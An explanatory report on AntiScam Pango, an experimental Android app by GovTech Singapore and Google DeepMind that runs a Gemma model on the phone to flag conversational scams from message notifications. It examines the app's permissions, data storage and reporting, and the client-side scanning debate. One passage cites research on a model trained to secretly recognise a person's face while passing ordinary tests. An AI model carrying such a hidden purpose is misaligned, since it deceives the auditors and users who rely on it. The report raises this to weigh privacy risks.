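# The GovTech Singapore and Google DeepMind on-device scam detector built on Gemma

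## What did GovTech Singapore and Google DeepMind announce, and what has been released?

AntiScam Pango is an experimental Android app that warns people when a message or chat on their phone looks like a scam. It covers SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram. The Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech) developed it with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. An AI model on the phone judges the messages, so the app does not have to send their text to a company's or the government's computers first. After a warning, the user decides what to do next.

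The project mainly targets conversational scams, in which a fraudster wins the victim's trust over several messages, sometimes over several days, before asking for money or login details. *Google crea AI anti-truffa che analizza i messaggi sullo smartphone*, an Italian news report from Punto Informatico, gives the example of a fake recruiter who chats about a job for days before asking for a fee to complete the hiring. The first messages in such a chat can look ordinary.

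### The agency, the laboratory and the model

GovTech builds and runs much of the technology people in Singapore use to deal with their government. It is part of the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), whose minister is Josephine Teo. The agency turned ten in 2026. Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How (2026) said in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at STACK x Cybersecurity Conference* that citizens now complete 99% of their government transactions digitally. Singpass, the national digital identity, alone supports more than 41 million transactions a month.

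Singapore already has a public anti-scam service, ScamShield, which includes a telephone helpline (1799), an app for iPhone and Android, a website and alert channels on WhatsApp. The ScamShield app, which is separate from Pango, blocks scam calls, filters scam SMS and lets people check calls, websites and messages they find suspicious.

Google DeepMind makes Gemini, the large models behind Google's own AI products, and Gemma, a family of small models. Anyone can download Gemma's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to text. An outside organisation such as GovTech can therefore adapt a Gemma model for its own purpose and run it on ordinary phones, which it could not do with a model that Google offers only through its data centres.

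### Fine-tuning, on-device processing and end-to-end encryption

Google supplies Gemma models trained on a large body of general text. They can summarise a letter or answer a question, but they have not been prepared specifically for Singapore's scams. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task. For scam detection, each example would typically be a conversation labelled with the correct verdict. The model gives its own verdict, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct one more likely. Repeating this over many examples makes the model better at the task. According to Punto Informatico, Google and GovTech used anonymised scam reports and information on how local fraudsters operate for this project.

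On-device processing means that the phone stores the model's weights, loads them into memory when there is something to check, and runs the model on its own processor. AI services usually send the user's text to a server instead, run a much larger model there and send back the answer. GovTech says in AntiScam Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?* that the app needs no internet connection to scan messages, and that nothing leaves the phone except the scam reports a user chooses to submit and, if the user switches them on, aggregated statistics. The drawback is that the model has to fit into a phone's memory, which is why GovTech recommends the app for newer phones.

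End-to-end encryption is the reason for accepting that drawback. The sender's device scrambles a message so that only the receiver's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message has only the scrambled version, so neither its servers nor a government agency watching the network can check the text for fraud. The receiving phone unscrambles the message for its owner to read, and a program on that phone can then examine the text without weakening the encryption. WhatsApp encrypts personal chats this way by default. Telegram does so only in its optional "secret chats", and SMS does not do it at all. For ordinary Telegram chats and SMS, the case for on-device scanning is less about necessity than privacy. A telephone company could in principle scan every SMS, but it would have to read everybody's messages to do it.

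### From September to November 2026

The first public hint of the detector came on 2 September 2026, when GovTech published an interview with Jian Ming, the technical lead of its Anti-Scam Products team. *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots* (2026) deals mostly with scam websites. The team's software starts from one malicious site, traces others that share its domains, page titles or registrants, and triggers takedowns. It issues legal orders automatically in the clearest cases, which used to need a police officer's review, and passes doubtful cases to human analysts. This system only works when there is a website to find. Jian Ming named malicious social media advertisements and encrypted messaging apps as the next problem, and said of the apps that "we are exploring device-level protection against scams".

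GovTech and Google DeepMind announced their collaboration on 14 October, the second day of Singapore International Cyber Week, a government-hosted cybersecurity conference. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026), a post on DeepMind's blog, presented lightweight Gemma models that run on the phone and intercept conversational scams in private chats with "zero cloud data egress", meaning that no data is sent to remote servers. According to Punto Informatico's summary of the post, a light program first checks incoming messages, and if it finds a risk, a specialised Gemma model examines a wider set of messages.

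Teo gave the opening address that day. In *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams*, Siew (2026) reported the minister's argument that if devices can "recognise signs of manipulation early", they can help potential victims avoid losing money or credentials (passwords and other login details) while their personal messages stay where they are. Teo called this "stronger protection while preserving privacy". Privacy depends on design choices about where the computing happens and what the app may read and send, while stronger protection depends on how many scams the model catches and what people do when they see the warning.

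The scam detector was one of several announcements. Much of the summary of Teo's address on the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Speeches* page is about quantum computers, which may one day break some of today's encryption. Teo announced guidance for organisations to complete their move to quantum-safe methods by 2035, and a grant for early pilots. Singapore also joined Google's Fairwind Program, which is separate from the scam detector. The program gives defenders of computer systems access to the Gemini 4 Argon model and to CodeMender, a tool for finding and repairing flaws in software. Google and the government had worked on scams before. Siew reported that an earlier protection for Android phones had blocked more than 3.3 million attempts to install potentially malicious apps, on more than 770,000 devices.

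GovTech presented a beta, or public test version, of Pango at its STACK 2026 conference on 4 November, three weeks after the announcement. Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026), a short report from a small technology news site, reports both the presentation and the beta's availability on Google Play, Google's app shop. It also reports that the app explains why it flags a message as suspicious, does not block or delete anything, and for now recognises mainly scams written in English. GovTech's undated help pages for AntiScam Pango cover topics including the permissions the app needs, how long it keeps scanned messages on the phone and what happens to a user's data after deletion.

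### When the public could first use it

News reports disagree about the release date. Punto Informatico wrote on 14 October 2026 that the technology was not yet available to the general public, and that nobody outside the project knew which messaging services or phones it would support. But the Thai news site Post Today reported on 4 November that the model had been open for use in Singapore since 14 October.

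The Italian account is much the likelier. Other reporters who covered the announcement on the day also described unfinished work:

- The Singapore broadcaster's headline, in CNA's *GovTech and Google DeepMind developing real-time detection of AI scams on devices* (2026), has the verb in the present tense.
- Ng (2026), in *Governments alone cannot solve emerging cyber threats*, a CNA video report, likewise had Singapore "working with Google to develop" the model.
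- In France, Legouge (2026), in *Google teste une IA capable de démasquer les escrocs*, called it an experimental AI.
- Siew wrote that the model "will be trained on local data", as if some of the training still lay ahead.

A day later Daws (2026), in *GovTech Singapore and Google DeepMind detail on-device Gemma scam detector*, wrote that the two organisations "have developed" the system. This means the system had been built, but a system can exist for months before anyone outside the team can install it. Post Today published its article on the afternoon of 4 November, the day of the STACK presentation, and listed the three messaging services that Pango covers but did not name the app. It probably mistook the announcement date for the release date. 4 November is the earliest date on which a report places the app on Google Play for the general public.

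### Whether Pango is the system from the October announcement

GovTech's help pages for Pango mention neither Google DeepMind nor Gemma, but they show that the app works as the announced system should. GovTech describes AntiScam Pango as a way to spot suspicious messages in real time, with AI that "runs entirely on your phone". The device, the kind of message and the privacy promise all match those in the DeepMind post.

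The explicit link comes from press reports. In a CNA report of 4 November, *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations*, Wong (2026) attributed the app to GovTech Singapore and Google DeepMind, as Radar Digital did on the same day. On 14 October, Singapore's Tamil-language daily, Tamil Murasu (2026), had described an anti-scam app for Android that the two organisations were building together. This was probably the same app, since the two partners are unlikely to have a second Android app for the same purpose in the same season.

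Pango is almost certainly the product of the collaboration that Teo and DeepMind announced. It is less certain that the beta contains the exact model that Geewax and de Andrés wrote about. The developers could have switched models during development, and the version on Google Play may be newer or older than the one described in October. A performance figure for one version, such as the 89% accuracy that Post Today reported, may not hold for another.

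### What GovTech advises people to use

GovTech advises on its help page that "for most people, ScamShield is the right choice", and describes AntiScam Pango as an experimental app for extra protection. One reason for the caution is that Pango needs deeper access to the phone, including permission to read notifications.

People can run both apps. GovTech explains that ScamShield blocks calls and filters SMS from numbers that people have already reported, so a scammer with a new number gets through until the first reports come in. AntiScam Pango examines the wording of each message as it arrives, so it can flag a sender whom nobody has reported. However, it scans only its three messaging channels. GovTech warns users to stay just as careful on Messenger, Instagram, WeChat, LINE and Signal, which the app does not check.

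iPhone owners cannot use Pango at all yet. Android has a built-in feature, the notification listener, that lets an app see other apps' notifications as they arrive, and Apple's system offers no equivalent for reading their text. GovTech says in its iPhone answer for AntiScam Pango that the team is researching other ways to bring the app to Apple's phones. The agency may also build some of Pango's features into ScamShield as they mature, which would bring them to a service that already runs on both kinds of phone. As of 4 November, Radar Digital reported, GovTech had given no timetable for that.

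## Which scams is it meant to catch, and why do other defences miss them?

People in Singapore reported 16,821 scams in the first half of 2026 and lost about S$410.6 million to them, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Cases fell 14.4% from the first half of 2025, and losses fell 17.9%. The police's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* gives 37,308 cases and S$913.1 million in losses for 2025, down from 51,501 cases and S$1.11 billion in 2024. The true totals must be higher, since some victims never go to the police.

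Most victims lose fairly small sums. The median loss in the first half of 2026 was S$1,350, and only 4.7% of cases involved S$100,000 or more. The commonest scams are also among the cheapest for the victim:

| Scam type, January to June 2026 | Cases | Total losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce (goods that never arrive) | 3,865 | S$8.3 million | S$2,200 |
| Phishing (stolen card or login details) | 3,104 | S$9.6 million | S$3,100 |
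| Investment | 2,256 | S$169.8 million | S$75,300 |
| Job | 2,247 | S$34.9 million | S$15,500 |
| Impersonation of government officials | 1,363 | S$90.8 million | S$66,600 |
| Business email compromise (faked business emails) | 262 | S$57.3 million | S$219,000 |

Pango mainly targets conversational scams, which the police do not count as a separate type. The closest police categories are investment, job and internet love scams, which usually need days or weeks of chat. Together they made up 29% of cases in the first half of 2026 but 52% of losses. Scammers posing as government officials also depend on conversation, but mostly by phone call, which Pango does not check.

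Scams now begin most often on messaging platforms, which account for 27.6% of cases, followed by social media (26.7%), online shopping platforms (11.2%) and phone calls (9.7%). In 2025, social media ranked first. Cases that began with a phone call then fell by 49.1% in a year and those from social media by 23.7%, while those from messaging platforms fell by only 2.0%.

Pango covers WhatsApp, Telegram and SMS, where about 9,000 cases began in 2025, or roughly 24% of the year's total. WhatsApp accounted for 53.5% of the 9,355 messaging cases and Telegram for 37.9%, and another 450 cases began by SMS. This estimate counts only the first contact. Many investment scams start with an advertisement on social media and continue in a WhatsApp group, where Pango might still catch them.

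In 80.8% of the cases in the first half of 2026, the victims sent the money themselves, in what the police call "self-effected transfers". Safer logins do little against these because the real customer is the one logging in. In Asia News Network's *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024*, a police officer named Chew said that scammers "groom" people with assets, and that by the time victims realise, "the money is long gone". Some victims still believe the scammer after the police have spoken to them. Since July 2025 the police have been able to order banks to restrict such a victim's account, and they had issued 18 of these orders by the end of June 2026.

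### Three claims about the scale

Post Today reported that Singapore has lost more than S$4 billion to scams since 2019 and that scams make up over half of all crime. It also reported that 80% of the losses came from fraudsters who won their victims over by talking to them.

The first claim is correct and conservative. The yearly totals from 2021 to 2025 add up to S$3.97 billion, and the first half of 2026 brings the sum to S$4.38 billion, even without 2019 and 2020.

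The second claim is probably right too. The police call scams "the dominant crime type". DollarsAndSense, a personal finance site, reported twice as many scam and cybercrime cases as physical crimes in 2025. At that ratio, scams alone would be about 59% of the total.

The 80% figure is misleading. It matches the police's figure for self-effected transfers, which is a share of cases, not money, and covers much more than slow manipulation. For example, someone who pays a stranger S$50 for Pokémon cards that never arrive has made a self-effected transfer, perhaps after exchanging three messages. The figure therefore doesn't show that four-fifths of Singapore's scams involve the long conversations Pango is meant to detect.

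### How a fake recruiter works

The fake recruiter in Punto Informatico's example is running a simple form of job scam. An invented case shows the difficulty:

- **Monday:** A woman who has been applying for part-time work gets a WhatsApp message. The sender gives his name and agency and asks whether she is still looking.
- **Tuesday:** He asks about her experience and the hours she can work.
- **Wednesday:** He describes the job, which is reviewing hotels from home. The pay is good but not absurd.
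- **Thursday:** He tells her she has the job and asks for her full name and a bank account number for her salary.
- **Friday:** He asks her to transfer S$80 for a background check. She will get it back with her first pay, but the place goes to someone else if she does not pay by tonight.

A real recruiter could have sent any of the messages from Monday to Thursday. A program that checked each one separately would have to let them all through or flag many honest recruiters. Even a request for S$80 is ordinary by itself, since friends, landlords and sports clubs often send them. Friday's message is suspicious because it comes from a stranger who made the first contact, promised an income, never met the applicant, and now wants her to pay her employer. To detect this, a program needs the earlier messages as well as the latest one. It also has to work quickly, because the strongest evidence arrives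 only when she is about to pay.

The job scams that the Singapore Police Force describes are often more elaborate. Victims do simple tasks, such as rating restaurants or liking posts, and receive small commissions at first. The scammers then offer better-paid tasks that require increasingly large deposits. In one variant from 2025, victims ran what they believed was their own online shop. They bought the stock with their own money and watched their balance rise on a website that the scammers controlled. By the time the scammers asked for a large sum, they had already paid these victims several times, which made them seem more trustworthy.

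### ScamShield's number lists and SMS filter

ScamShield checks incoming calls and SMS against a police list of numbers linked to scams. According to ScamShield's *Block and filter scams*, an algorithm on the phone also assesses the text of SMS from unknown numbers. The app moves a suspicious SMS to the junk folder on an iPhone, but on Android it can only notify the user that a scam message has arrived.

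The number list lags behind scammers because the authorities have to review users' reports of new senders, which ScamShield warns "may take some time", and scammers change numbers in the meantime. The police cut off more than 47,500 mobile lines and 37,500 WhatsApp lines in the first half of 2026. Jian Ming's interview with GovTech compares blocking numbers to "whack-a-mole" because a scammer whose number is blocked switches to another SIM card.

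The text filter can catch scam texts from a number that nobody has reported, but only at the start of a contact. ScamShield's *Are there any privacy concerns with using the app?* explains that the app does not read SMS from saved contacts and stops filtering an unknown sender once the user has engaged them in conversation. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it largely excludes scams that rely on conversation. If the recruiter had used SMS, the filter would have stopped checking the recruiter's messages after the applicant's first reply on Monday.

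The filter does not run on WhatsApp or Telegram. Users can manually submit messages from either service for checking, and people had made 2.88 million checks of all kinds with the app by the middle of 2026. Manual checking helps people who are already suspicious, but the applicant has no reason to check a question about her working hours.

### Link checking

GovTech uses the Scam Analytics and Tactical Intervention System (SATIS) against scam websites. According to GovTech's *Scam prevention*, visitors to a site it has caught may see a red warning from Google, a police notice or a dead page. By mid-2026, SATIS was analysing more than 600,000 websites a day. The police disrupted over 52,200 scam-related sites in the first half of that year, 72% more than a year earlier.

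SATIS can also check the links in messages. Open Government Products, the government team that develops ScamShield, tested it for this purpose and reported that it caught over 90% of harmful links, compared with 70% for the method then in use.

This is a strong defence against phishing, in which scammers steal through a fake website. The recruiter needs no website, only a bank account to receive the S$80. Some job scammers send links to genuine shops. They ask victims to take screenshots of products there and then pay for them in advance, into a "business account" that belongs to the scammers. A link checker would find nothing wrong with those links because the shops are genuine.

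### Google Play's block on risky installations

Other scammers persuade people to install a malicious app, often one that imitates a well-known messaging, gaming or shopping app. Google began a pilot against this in Singapore in 2024, with the Cyber Security Agency. Google Play Protect, the security software on most Android phones, blocks an installation automatically when two conditions hold:

- The app comes from a web browser, a messaging app or a file manager and not from an app shop. This is called sideloading.
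- The app asks for any of four sensitive permissions. Fraudsters use these to intercept one-time passwords in SMS or notifications and to spy on the screen.

Google (2024) analysed the major families of fraud malware that exploit these permissions and found that over 95% of installations came from sideloading. Siew reported 3.3 million blocked attempts in Singapore. That is more than four per device, so the total probably includes people who tried to install the same app repeatedly, and it does not mean that 3.3 million thefts were prevented. Google has extended the protection to 185 markets and reports that it blocked 266 million attempts worldwide in 2025.

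The police reported a significant fall in losses from malware-enabled scams in 2025, which is consistent with the block on sideloading working, though other measures may have contributed. But scammers don't need malware if they can persuade a victim to make a bank transfer. According to the police, investment scammers also now get around the block by sending some victims to fake investment apps in the official app stores.

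### Scanning on the company's servers

Telephone companies can check SMS messages as they pass through the network. With the government's help, they blocked over 11 million potential scam SMS and more than 70 million potential scam calls in the first half of 2026. End-to-end encryption prevents WhatsApp from scanning personal chats in the same way.

The company can still see how old an account is, how many strangers it messages and how often people report it. These signals should work well against an account that sends one job offer to thousands of people, but they are likely to work less well against a patient scammer posing as a recruiter in a dozen conversations, because that account behaves much like a real recruiter's.

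### The August 2026 codes of practice

On 17 August 2026 the police issued three codes of practice under the Online Criminal Harms Act, which lets the authorities impose anti-scam duties on online services. There is one code each for messaging and conferencing, social media, and e-commerce. AsiaOne's *Combatting scams* (2026) lists the seven services under the messaging code: WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, Apple's iMessage and FaceTime, Google Messages and Google Meet.

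The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026) requires these services, among other things, to:

- get a user's consent before an unknown account can add them to a group or channel
- let users silence, filter or block messages from people outside their contact list
- show warnings or risk indicators when an unknown or suspicious account makes contact, along with details such as the account's age and country
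- keep users from adopting names and logos on an official list, which includes those of government agencies and lookalike spellings
- limit how many new chats and groups an account can start after suspicious activity
- assess users' scam reports and act on them within 24 hours.

Services have two months to comply with the rules on banned names and on how unknown senders appear, and six months for the rest. AsiaOne gave the deadlines as 30 September 2026 and 31 January 2027, so most of the measures were not yet due when GovTech presented Pango's beta. The government has proposed penalties of up to S$10 million for services that do not comply.

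Some of these rules should make a real difference to investment scams. A lawyer named Leong told Singapore Law Watch that the consent rule will interrupt the common method of adding people to groups full of fake mentors and fabricated profit screenshots. Lim, of Nanyang Technological University, called the country label "an effective reality check" for users who know nobody in the country shown.

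The effect of the earlier codes, from June 2024, is less clear. Cases on the services they covered fell by 36.5% in 2025, faster than the 27.6% fall in all scams, and the police took this as a sign that the codes were working. But in the first half of 2026, cases on designated services fell by 14.1%, no faster than scams overall.

The new rules apply mainly when a stranger first gets in touch, and a conversational scammer can get past that stage with the victim's cooperation. The police describe investment scammers who advertise free tips, wait for people to leave their contact details, and then invite them to a WhatsApp group, which they agree to join. The special display for unknown senders ends once the user saves the account as a contact, as people naturally do with a recruiter's number. The list of banned names protects government agencies, but a scammer can invent a recruitment agency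 that isn't on the list.

Some scammers impersonate people the victim knows. In 391 cases in the first half of 2026, scammers took over a WhatsApp account and messaged the owner's contacts, typically to ask for an emergency loan. The code requires the account holder's consent before a login from a new device, which should make such takeovers harder. But when one succeeds, the message appears under a friend's name and comes from a number the victim has already saved, so only the wording can reveal the scam.

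The code requires services to detect scams proactively but does not specify how to do this when they cannot read the messages. One option is to analyse messages on the phone, and Google and WhatsApp have begun adding scam warnings to their own products.

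## What can the app read on a phone, and what leaves it?

Pango reads messages from notifications, the previews that appear on an Android phone's screen when a message arrives. It does not open WhatsApp or Telegram, and it cannot access their chat files. Android normally prevents apps from reading each other's data, and the notification listener is one of the few approved exceptions.

Suppose the fake recruiter asks for the S$80 on WhatsApp. The message takes this route:

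1. The recruiter's phone encrypts the message, and WhatsApp's servers pass on the scrambled version.
2. WhatsApp on the applicant's phone unscrambles it with keys stored on that phone.
3. WhatsApp creates a notification with the sender's name and the text, and gives it to Android to display.
4. Android displays it and passes a copy to every app that has notification access, including Pango.
5. Pango analyses the text on the phone, keeps a copy, and shows a warning if it finds signs of a scam.

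The first four steps are how WhatsApp and Android work on any phone, and the fifth follows GovTech's description of Pango.

This leaves the encryption intact, since Pango never handles the keys. But once WhatsApp has put the text in a notification, any app with the right permission can read it. The applicant already had to trust WhatsApp and the people she wrote to with her chats, and now she also has to trust Pango.

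The people who write to her have no say in this. A friend who sends her something private on WhatsApp will not know that a second app has read it and stored a copy. If one member of a group chat has Pango, the app can scan what everyone else writes.

### What notification access exposes

According to GovTech's help answers, AntiScam Pango needs two permissions. One gives it access to the notification listener so it can read messages, and the other lets it show notifications so it can warn users. GovTech says the app reads only the preview text of new messages. Users can withdraw either permission at any time in the phone's settings, but the app cannot protect them without both.

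The listener permission covers much more than Pango needs. According to Android's developer documentation, the system calls the listener service whenever an app posts or removes a notification. Each call delivers the name of the app, the time, the title (usually the sender's name) and the text. A chat notification often contains several unread messages, each with its sender. A listener can also dismiss notifications, postpone them and press their buttons, including "reply", which smartwatches use to answer messages.

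By default, Android also passes bank alerts, email subject lines and calendar reminders to Pango, whose own software has to ignore them. The "Apps to Scan" switches for SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram are part of that software. For a firmer limit, owners can choose in Android itself which apps' notifications a listener receives. Android has had this control since version 12, and Radar Digital reports that Pango needs Android 12 or higher, so every phone that can run the app should have it. Android 15 and later also hide one-time passwords from most listeners.

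AntiScam Pango's *What are the optional permissions* lists three more permissions, all optional. One lets the app display a warning on top of whatever the user is doing, so the user doesn't miss it among other notifications. Another switches on analytics. The third gives access to the contact list, which Pango uses to tell saved contacts from strangers and reduce unnecessary alerts. GovTech says the list never leaves the phone.

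GovTech writes in AntiScam Pango's *What does the app do with my messages?* that the app reads message notifications "and nothing else". This is true only for users who leave contact access off.

GovTech says that Pango, unlike ScamShield's SMS filter, also flags suspicious content from saved contacts, so it can detect a scammer who has taken over a friend's account.

Notification access is also one of the four permissions that trigger Google Play Protect's block on sideloaded apps, because fraudsters want it too. A criminal could pose as a government officer and tell a victim to install a fake copy of Pango, and the request for notification access would seem plausible coming from an anti-scam app. Play Protect should block many such copies if they come from a website or a chat, but it is still safer to find Pango on Google Play than to follow a link in a message.

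### Messages the app cannot read

GovTech is open about most of the gaps. AntiScam Pango's *Are there messages the app might miss?* gives the first two below, and its other help answers give the rest:

- **Muted chats.** If a muted chat produces no notification, Pango has nothing to read.
- **Messages that arrive while the chat is open.** Messaging apps usually don't notify people about a conversation they are already looking at.
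- **Earlier history.** The listener delivers notifications from the time the user grants access. Pango cannot open a messaging app and scroll back, so it knows nothing of a scam's first two weeks if the user installs it in the third.
- **Other apps.** Pango ignores every service except SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram. This is GovTech's choice, since Android would deliver the other notifications too.
- **iPhones.** Apple's system has no notification listener.

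The open chat is probably the most damaging gap. People tend to have a chat open during a fast exchange, and a scammer who wants quick payment will try to keep the victim replying. If the applicant is answering the recruiter on Friday evening when he asks for the S$80, Pango may miss the one message that reveals the scam, even if the scammer doesn't know about the app.

The way notifications work creates more gaps, which GovTech's answer does not list. A photo or voice message usually produces a notification with a label such as "Photo", so Pango would miss a scam pitch inside a screenshot. WhatsApp hides the text of chats that the user has locked, and Telegram lets people turn off message previews. In each case, Pango can detect that a message arrived but can't see what it contains. All these gaps lower the share of real scams that Pango can catch, however good its model is.

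Users can create another gap by accident. AntiScam Pango's *What happens if a safe message gets flagged by mistake?* describes a "Mark as Safe" button that dismisses the warning and adds the sender to a list of safe senders, whose messages the app does not flag again. This is useful when a user's landlord often asks for money. But a victim who trusts the recruiter may press it, perhaps because he has told her that the app often makes mistakes. Pango would then not flag his messages until she removed him from the list.

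GovTech says in AntiScam Pango's *Will you add more apps?* that it is considering which platforms to add next and gives priority to those where scams are reaching people. With each addition, the app would catch more scams but also read more.

### Whether it reads the user's own replies

The sources don't establish whether Pango can see messages the user sends after installing it. GovTech says that the app cannot see anything "sent or received before you installed it". That statement covers only earlier messages, though it could be read as implying that Pango sees those the user sends later.

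Android's design suggests that Pango misses most replies, since there is no reason to notify people of messages they have just typed. The main exception is a reply typed directly into a notification. Android advises developers to add such a reply to the notification so that the user can see it went through, and a listener could then read it.

If so, Pango usually has only the other person's half of the conversation. That half contains the strongest signs of a scam, such as the request for money, but the user's replies can change what those signs mean. "Please send the $80 tonight" reads differently after "Can I pay you back for dinner?" than after "When do I start work?" Reading only one side protects the user's privacy better but makes detection less accurate.

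### What the phone stores

Pango keeps the messages it scans on the phone so that users can look back at them. Users can choose to keep them for 7, 14 or 28 days, and GovTech recommends 14. The app then deletes them automatically and permanently, according to AntiScam Pango's *How long are scanned messages saved on my phone?* Pango appears to keep harmless messages as well as flagged ones. The phone also stores the list of safe senders and the user's settings. Deleting the app deletes all of this data, according to AntiScam Pango's *What happens to my data if I delete the app?*

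Storing messages on the phone avoids creating a central database of private messages, which would be a serious target for hackers. But it does create a second copy on the phone. If someone sets WhatsApp messages to disappear after 24 hours, Pango may still keep the text for up to four weeks. GovTech does not explain whether the app removes its copy when the sender deletes a message. A controlling partner who has the phone's passcode, or a police officer who has lawfully seized the phone, might find messages in Pango that are no longer in WhatsApp.

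GovTech also says the records "are not backed up to us". Android can back up apps' data to the owner's Google account unless the developer switches this off, so that statement alone does not rule out a copy on Google's servers. But GovTech also says the records are stored only on the phone, which implies that it has excluded them from these backups. An engineer could confirm this in a few minutes by checking the app's installation file.

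### What the app sends

Scam reports are the clearest case of data leaving the phone. When a user reports a message, the app sends its text and the sender's number or handle for review. GovTech says AntiScam Pango shows users what a report contains before they send it. Users cannot withdraw a report afterwards, so it is worth some thought before sending, because it contains someone else's words and contact details, and that person may be innocent.

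Analytics are off by default. Users who turn them on let the app send "aggregated information about scam patterns" to GovTech's servers, without the contents of messages, to help improve the AI models. GovTech does not specify how the information is aggregated. Each phone might add up its own user's alerts, such as three suspected job scams in a week, and send the total. GovTech would then receive figures about one person, even if it later merged them with everyone else's. Or the system might combine figures from many phones so that GovTech never receives any one user's figures, which would protect people better.

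Radar Digital reports that the app may also transmit "technical data necessary for operation", separately from the analytics that users authorise. GovTech's help answers do not mention this data, and Radar Digital does not describe it. It might be routine, such as crash reports or a check for a newer version of the model. Any connection to a server also reveals the phone's internet address.

| Data | What happens to it | The user's control |
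|---|---|---|
| Scanned messages | Stay on the phone | Delete after 7, 14 or 28 days |
| Safe senders list | Stays on the phone | Review or remove senders |
| Contact list | App reads it on the phone | Optional permission |
| Scam reports | Leave the phone for review | Sent only on request, no withdrawal |
| Analytics | Go to GovTech's servers | Off by default |
| Technical data | Unclear | Unclear |

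GovTech's answers about AntiScam Pango are inconsistent about what leaves the phone. Under *Can anyone else see my private messages?*, GovTech writes that a scam report is "the only information that ever leaves your phone", but two of its other answers also list analytics. The first claim is correct for people who leave analytics off, apart from any technical data. The inconsistency looks like careless drafting rather than concealment, but GovTech should correct it, since people read these answers to decide whether to trust the app.

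In October, Geewax and de Andrés used the phrase "zero cloud data egress" for the system. This is accurate for how the model reaches its verdict but wrong for the whole app, because Pango can send reports and analytics. A more exact promise, and still a strong one, would be that no message leaves the phone unless the user sends it. GovTech makes this promise in its longer answers.

### What outsiders can check

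Much of this is testable by people outside GovTech:

- **Offline scanning.** Turn off Wi-Fi and mobile data, and have a friend send an obvious scam by SMS, which can still arrive over the telephone network. A warning would show that Pango can judge messages without the internet. It would not show that the app sends nothing once the connection returns.
- **Network traffic.** A researcher can record which servers the app contacts, when, and how much it sends. The app's connections are presumably encrypted, so reading their contents takes a specially prepared phone. A burst of data after every WhatsApp message would look suspicious even without that.
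- **The installation file.** Anyone can download it and list the permissions and outside software it contains. Exodus Privacy, a French non-profit, publishes such scans of Android apps, including one of a different app signed by GovTech. These scans show what an app is able to do but not what it actually does.
- **The source code.** Published code would let experts follow a message from the listener to its deletion. They would also need a way to confirm that the app on Google Play comes from that code.
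- **The privacy policy.** This and the data summary on Google Play show what GovTech has committed itself to. Developers write both themselves, so they are promises rather than evidence.

An independent audit could combine all of these and also inspect GovTech's servers, which nobody can do from a phone. No such audit, published traffic test or release of Pango's source code is publicly known. Radar Digital notes that nobody has independently verified the app's effectiveness in broad use, and the same seems to be true of its privacy, so for now users have to rely on GovTech's own account. The lack of verification isn't surprising for a beta that came out in November 2026, and it isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

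Users also have different legal protection than they would with a commercial app. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, which governs how companies handle personal data, does not apply to public agencies. The government has separate rules for them, including criminal penalties for officials who misuse data. A user who suspects GovTech of breaking its promise would therefore be complaining to another part of the government.

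### The objection to scanning on devices

Many security researchers oppose scanning messages on people's own devices, which they call client-side scanning. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and eleven others, is the best-known statement of their case. It responded to proposals to search phones for illegal material and report any matches to the authorities. Apple had announced such a plan two months earlier. iPhones would have compared photos with a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to Apple's cloud storage, and after a certain number of matches, Apple's staff would have reviewed them and reported the user. Apple postponed the plan after an outcry and abandoned it in 2022.

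Abelson and colleagues argued that such scanning gets around encryption without breaking it, because software on the phone reads a message before it is encrypted and reports what it finds. A scanner searches everyone who has it, whereas a court order normally targets one suspect. Someone could also make a scanner for child abuse images look for political cartoons just by updating its database, and users would not notice. They added that scanners give hackers another way into the phone, and that criminals can study the software on their own phones and learn to evade it.

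Kulshrestha and Mayer, two Princeton computer scientists, built such a system and came to the same worry. Their 2021 paper, *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, showed how a service could match pictures against a secret list without reading everything people send. They then warned publicly that governments could use the same design for censorship and surveillance, since nothing in it restricted the list to images of child abuse.

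Hidden purposes can be even harder to find in AI models. Jain, Crețu, Cully and de Montjoye showed in 2023 that an image-matching model could be trained to secretly recognise a particular person's face while still doing its official job well. Pango's model reads text, so the result does not apply directly, but it suggests that examining a model's weights or testing it on ordinary scams may not reveal everything the model responds to.

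### Why Pango is different, and what could change

Pango's defenders can fairly reply that people choose to install the app, that it warns only them, and that it reports nothing by itself. The researchers mainly object to software that searches a person's phone on somebody else's behalf, whereas Pango works for the phone's owner, as a spam filter or antivirus program does. If it wrongly flags a message from the owner's brother, the owner sees an unnecessary warning and the police hear nothing about it. A scammer can still study the app and learn to evade it, which makes Pango less useful but not dangerous.

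The reply is incomplete because the owner's consent does not cover the people who write to her, and the extra copies on the phone are a risk even if GovTech behaves perfectly. More importantly, all three parts of the reply depend on decisions that GovTech could reverse.

An ordinary Android app cannot give itself notification access, so GovTech could not begin reading the messages of existing ScamShield users by quietly adding Pango's features to that app. Users would first have to grant access on a settings screen. Once they have, Android does not require new consent when an update changes what the app does with the text. Android also grants internet permission automatically, so a future version of Pango could upload every flagged message without a new permission request.

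Singapore has used such a default before. When ScamShield came to Android, the Singapore Police Force (2022) announced that scam SMS detected by the app would go to the police and the National Crime Prevention Council to keep the app up to date. The purpose was reasonable, and a central collection of scam messages helps protect other people. The same default in Pango would be much more intrusive because the app also reads private chats, including those with friends and family. If, for example, 100,000 people used Pango, each received 50 messages a day, and the app wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000, automatic reporting would send the government 5,000 harmless private messages every day.

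Processing can also move off the phone. According to PCWPlus' *A scammerek már nem látják a bejelentkezési adatainkat Androidon*, a Hungarian news report from the day after DeepMind's announcement, a new mode in Google Messages will analyse chats with unknown senders partly in the cloud if users agree. It will use Google's larger Gemini models there to recognise more sophisticated scams. GovTech will have the same reason to use the cloud if the small model on the phone misses too many scams.

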